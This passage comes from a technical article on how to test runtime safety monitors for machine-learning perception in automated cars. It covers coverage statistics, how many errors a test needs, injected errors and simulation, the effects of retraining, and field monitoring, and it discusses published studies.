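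Standard scores can also hide the false-alarm rate. One score in Ferreira and colleagues' survey is the share of invalid inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of valid ones. At ten images a second, rejecting the other 5% means up to 1,800 needless signals an hour. Another score, the area under the ROC curve, summarises performance over all possible thresholds, including many that no car could use. A safety team needs to know the coverage at the threshold the car will use, with the persistence rule switched on.

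### What tests of monitors have found

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021), which Ferreira and colleagues cite in their survey, is an earlier comparison of three published monitors on 79 datasets. The monitors were about as accurate as one that signals at random, and on familiar data the image classifier did better without them.

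The monitors had scored better in their original papers because those papers tested only novelty, meaning objects of unknown classes. The developers of one monitor, ODIN, had also tuned it on unfamiliar data, which a real team doesn't have in advance. The image classifiers of 2021 are now outdated, but a monitor can still score well on the kind of threat its developers chose and badly on the rest.

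In a more recent comparison from aviation, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used the three measures above to test monitors for a network that finds the runway during landing. One kind of monitor checks the operating conditions, another looks for unfamiliar images, and a third looks for signs that the model is wrong. Combining them increased both the safety gain and the availability cost. The monitors ranked differently on normal and corrupted images, so a team that chooses a monitor by its results on artificial fog may choose the wrong one for clear days.

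For cars, the Connected Dependability Cage has progressed from a laboratory to a car park. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, tested its function monitor on a stationary model car at a scale of 1:8. This monitor compares the objects that a camera and a lidar camera report within a zone around the car. It gave the right result in all three test scenes:

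- It signalled when only the lidar camera detected a wooden dummy inside the zone.
- It ignored a dummy outside the zone.
- It accepted a traffic light that both sensors detected.

Only the first scene contained an error for the monitor to detect. The scenes also did not test two gaps in the design. Both object lists take their distances from the lidar camera, so comparing them cannot reveal an error in those distances. The monitor treats two empty lists as consistent, so it gives no warning if both sensors miss a person.

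In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a full-size Volkswagen ID.3. In one scenario, the obstacle in the vehicle's path was a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera model classified the box as a truck, the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle, and the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. In a second scenario, an anomaly monitor that looks for scenes unlike the training data flagged a person lying on the road, and the car stopped. The researchers describe the evaluation as qualitative, tested each monitor separately, and did not validate the switch to the fallback perception system, so the tests give no coverage figure.

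*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reports figures for a monitor that learns readable rules linking conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to the reliability of a YOLOv5 detector. The rules divide the conditions into ten groups. The detector is unreliable in two of them, which the paper excludes from the operational design domain. The paper then compares several monitors on validation images of real traffic, counting a missed object in the car's path as hazardous.

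| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.40 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.39 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 |

With 2,626 validation images, these rates correspond to about 13 hazardous misses. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them, and it reduces availability only slightly because it rarely signals. The neural network caught about 11, but it also raised needless alarms on 77% of the images. A monitor that signalled equally often but at random would catch about ten.

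The paper concludes that the fuzzy monitor can improve safety without compromising availability. For hazardous misses, the table supports the claim about availability but not the one about safety. The paper attributes the low safety gain to excluding unreliable conditions, which left little for a monitor to improve. But the other monitors caught some of the remaining misses. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for the same detector, but they don't, so small differences between the rows mean little.

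The test also scores each image separately, although a crash in the paper's scenario requires 14 missed frames. The test therefore cannot show whether a monitor would interrupt a dangerous run of misses.

### How many errors a test needs

Thirteen errors are far too few to confirm a coverage of 99%. If a monitor catches all of n independent hazardous errors, testers can claim a coverage of at least c with 95% confidence when

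cⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln c

Allowing one miss increases the number of errors needed by more than half.

| Coverage to show | Errors needed if the monitor misses none | Errors needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

By the same reasoning, the single discrepancy in the model-car test supports only 5% coverage. The FAME monitor's 29 catches out of 31 failures support 81%, and the neural network's 11 out of 13 support 59%.

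*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses a different formula for sampling error, v√(γ(1 − γ)/n), where γ is the measured rate and v depends on the confidence level. This approximation is unsuitable for a very good monitor, because if the monitor catches everything, γ is 1 and the calculated error is zero, even after three tests.

A monitor must also be much better than its requirement to have a good chance of passing. If its true coverage is exactly 99%, it has only a 5% chance of catching 299 errors in a row. At 99.9%, the chance is 74%. Testers should therefore decide before the test how many misses they will allow. If the monitor fails and developers repair it, the next test needs new errors, because the repair may work only for the old ones.

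Collecting the 299 errors on the road would take a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, about 20 years. In the invented failure budget, the detector makes a hazardous error in 4 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, so 299 errors require about 750,000 encounters. At one encounter every 100 hours, that is 75 million hours of driving.

Even this sample is too small, because the budget sets a separate coverage for each failure mode. The camera misses the pedestrian in every image in only one in 10,000 encounters, so collecting 299 errors of that kind takes about 3 million encounters. Testers can't count several images from the same encounter as separate errors, because those misses are not independent.

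Testing the function and monitor together takes fewer encounters. If 300,000 encounters pass without a hazardous error that the monitor fails to catch, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of such an error is at most 10⁻⁵ per encounter, which is the whole budget. The result does not show how much the function and the monitor each contribute, so it gives little guidance when one of them changes.

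Measuring false alarms requires a separate sample of ordinary driving. Showing that the monitor brakes needlessly at most once in 2 million kilometres takes about 6 million kilometres of driving without a needless emergency stop.

### What simulation and injected errors can replace

Testers can produce errors much faster by injecting them, as in the battery experiments. For example, they can delete a real pedestrian's entry from the detector's list and check whether the radar comparison stops the car. Repeating this 299 times is feasible on a test track. This method tests how the monitor matches objects, how fast it signals and whether the command reaches the brakes.

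Injection makes up for the rarity of real errors, but it can't show whether the function and the monitor fail together. The detector's real errors tend to occur in difficult conditions. If testers delete pedestrians at random from ordinary encounters, they measure how well the monitor detects pedestrians in those encounters. In the earlier heavy-rain example, they would measure a coverage of 99%, when the true coverage is 94%.

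Testers can use recordings to test whether the monitor delivers its coverage. They run the current detector on labelled recordings, collect the pedestrians it misses, and check whether the radar data from the same moments reveal them. If it was raining, the recordings include the rain's effect on both the detector's sensor and the radar. The fleet still has to encounter enough pedestrians who are hard to detect, but testers can reuse the recordings for the next version of the detector, provided that developers keep them out of the training data.

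Testers need a simulator to see how a scene would have changed if the car had braked, because a recording cannot show this. A simulator can also run the same drive with and without the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues, who found safety violations in simulation that tests on separate data had not revealed. They also warn of the gap between simulation and reality. If the simulated radar works perfectly in heavy rain, the monitor will appear to cover errors that it would miss on the road.

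| Method | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Injected errors | Logic, timing and reaction | Whether real errors occur where the monitor is weak |
| Replayed recordings | Whether the monitor detects the function's real errors | The effect of the car's reaction |
| Simulation | Accidents with and without the monitor | Sensor effects missing from the simulator |
| Road driving | The complete car in real conditions | Rare errors in sufficient numbers |

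A practical test plan starts by replaying recordings to estimate the share of real errors that the monitor detects. It then injects errors to measure how often a detection leads to braking in time. If the radar detects 99% of the missed pedestrians and the car brakes in time in 99% of those cases, coverage is only 98%.

### Why coverage changes when the model does

All these results apply to one version of the detector. According to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, a network with different weights probably has a different scope, so its perfect monitor is probably different too. If the detector changes in this way and the monitor does not, the monitor has a different set of errors to catch.

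The simulated-car experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, whose result the failure budget already uses, shows how unpredictable the effect is. They saved one neural driving controller at five stages of training and tested each version with the same monitor in 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor on, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash.

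In the lightest traffic, the results were as follows.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between the first and second stages, the controller's crash rate almost halved and the coverage stayed the same. By the fifth stage, the controller had improved much further, but the crashes it still caused were harder for the monitor to prevent. A team that tested only the first two stages might have missed this and concluded that retraining does not reduce coverage.

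An update makes the complete car safer only if

p′ × (1 − c′) < p × (1 − c)

where p is the function's error rate, c is the coverage, and the primes mark the values after the update. Between the second and fifth stages, the coverage had to stay above 0.586 for the car to benefit, and it did not.

The experiment could not show harm from false alarms, because it let the monitor brake only when a crash was imminent. At the fifth stage, the monitor gave a false alarm in 0.6% of simulation steps, or about 216 an hour at ten steps a second. In a real car, those alarms could cause collisions.

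Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the learned component requires a new quantitative assessment of the whole architecture, which is much more work than assessing the component and its monitor separately. Improving the detector adds to that work. If its error probability falls from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁴, collecting 299 errors takes four times as many encounters.

What a team has to measure again depends on what it changed.

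| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Detector retrained | Error probability and coverage for each failure mode, common causes, false alarms |
| Confidence threshold or tracker changed | The same, because the runs of missed detections change |
| Monitor's threshold or persistence changed | Coverage, false alarms, detection time |
| Camera or radar replaced | All of these, plus calibration |
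| Operational design domain widened | Encounter rate, and errors, coverage and false alarms in the new conditions |

False alarms belong in the first row even though the monitor has not changed. If the new detector reports slightly different positions for pedestrians, more radar objects will have no matching detection within 1 metre, and the comparison will signal more often.

A monitor that learns can adapt to the new detector. The fuzzy monitor, for instance, can update its rules after each retraining. But then both the detector and the monitor have changed, so the old coverage figure no longer applies to either.

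### How field data reopen the division

Tests before release can't include conditions that nobody thought of, so the team also has to check the coverage in the field. Recording all the sensor data is impractical. Aslam and colleagues (2026) put their project's output at 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre, or about 1.7 terabytes an hour at 50 km/h. The Connected Dependability Cage therefore records data when one of its monitors signals.

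Recordings of this kind are useful for retraining, but they cannot be used to measure the monitor's coverage. They contain only errors that the monitor caught, so the monitor would appear to catch every error. The car also needs other triggers for recording, such as a collision, hard braking by the driver or a pedestrian whom the detector first reports at a suspiciously short distance. Random samples can reveal errors that set off none of these triggers, but they will seldom include very rare ones.

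The true state of the scene usually isn't available in the car, so the recordings have to be labeled later. Ferreira and colleagues note that people, other sensors or other models can label them. They recommend repeating the evaluation periodically, because the data a car encounters change over time.

Retraining on field data can move a requirement from the monitor to the perception model without anyone deciding that it should. After the anomaly monitor flagged the scene with the person lying on the road, Aslam and colleagues retrained the perception model with the recorded data. On the second run, the model recognised the person, the monitor did not flag the scene and the car did not make an emergency stop. They present this as an improvement, and the model had learned something, but responsibility for people lying on the road had also moved from the monitor to the model.

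The second run repeated the scenario from the training recording, so it does not show that the detector recognises people lying in other positions, in other clothes or in different light. If the anomaly monitor now classifies such scenes as familiar and the detector misses the person, neither reacts. Before releasing the update, the team should state the detector's new requirement explicitly, test with people who were not in the training data, and count how often the detector and monitor fail together.

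Training on flagged scenes may also reduce the monitor's coverage, since it tends to remove the errors that the monitor already catches. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using a monitor's alerts in training makes this loss of coverage worse. Until this is tested, it would be prudent to train on errors from the other triggers too. Retraining can also bring back old errors, because networks may forget earlier knowledge when they learn new classes. The earlier tests therefore have to be repeated.

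The team should decide in advance which field results will lead it to reconsider how the requirements are divided. At the invented budget's rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ uncaught errors per encounter, the team would expect 2.4 in 300,000 encounters. If that rate is right, the probability of six or more is below 4%. Six uncaught errors would therefore be good reason to stop relying on the budget, even if nobody was hurt. A single error that testers can reproduce should prompt a review sooner, because it may recur in every car.

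The team then sorts the uncaught errors by failure mode and triggering condition. If most are cases where both the camera and the radar miss a pedestrian in heavy rain, the coverage figure in that row of the budget was wrong, and the team has to reassign that part of the requirement. The operator can keep the cars out of heavy rain until the team has developed and tested a solution.
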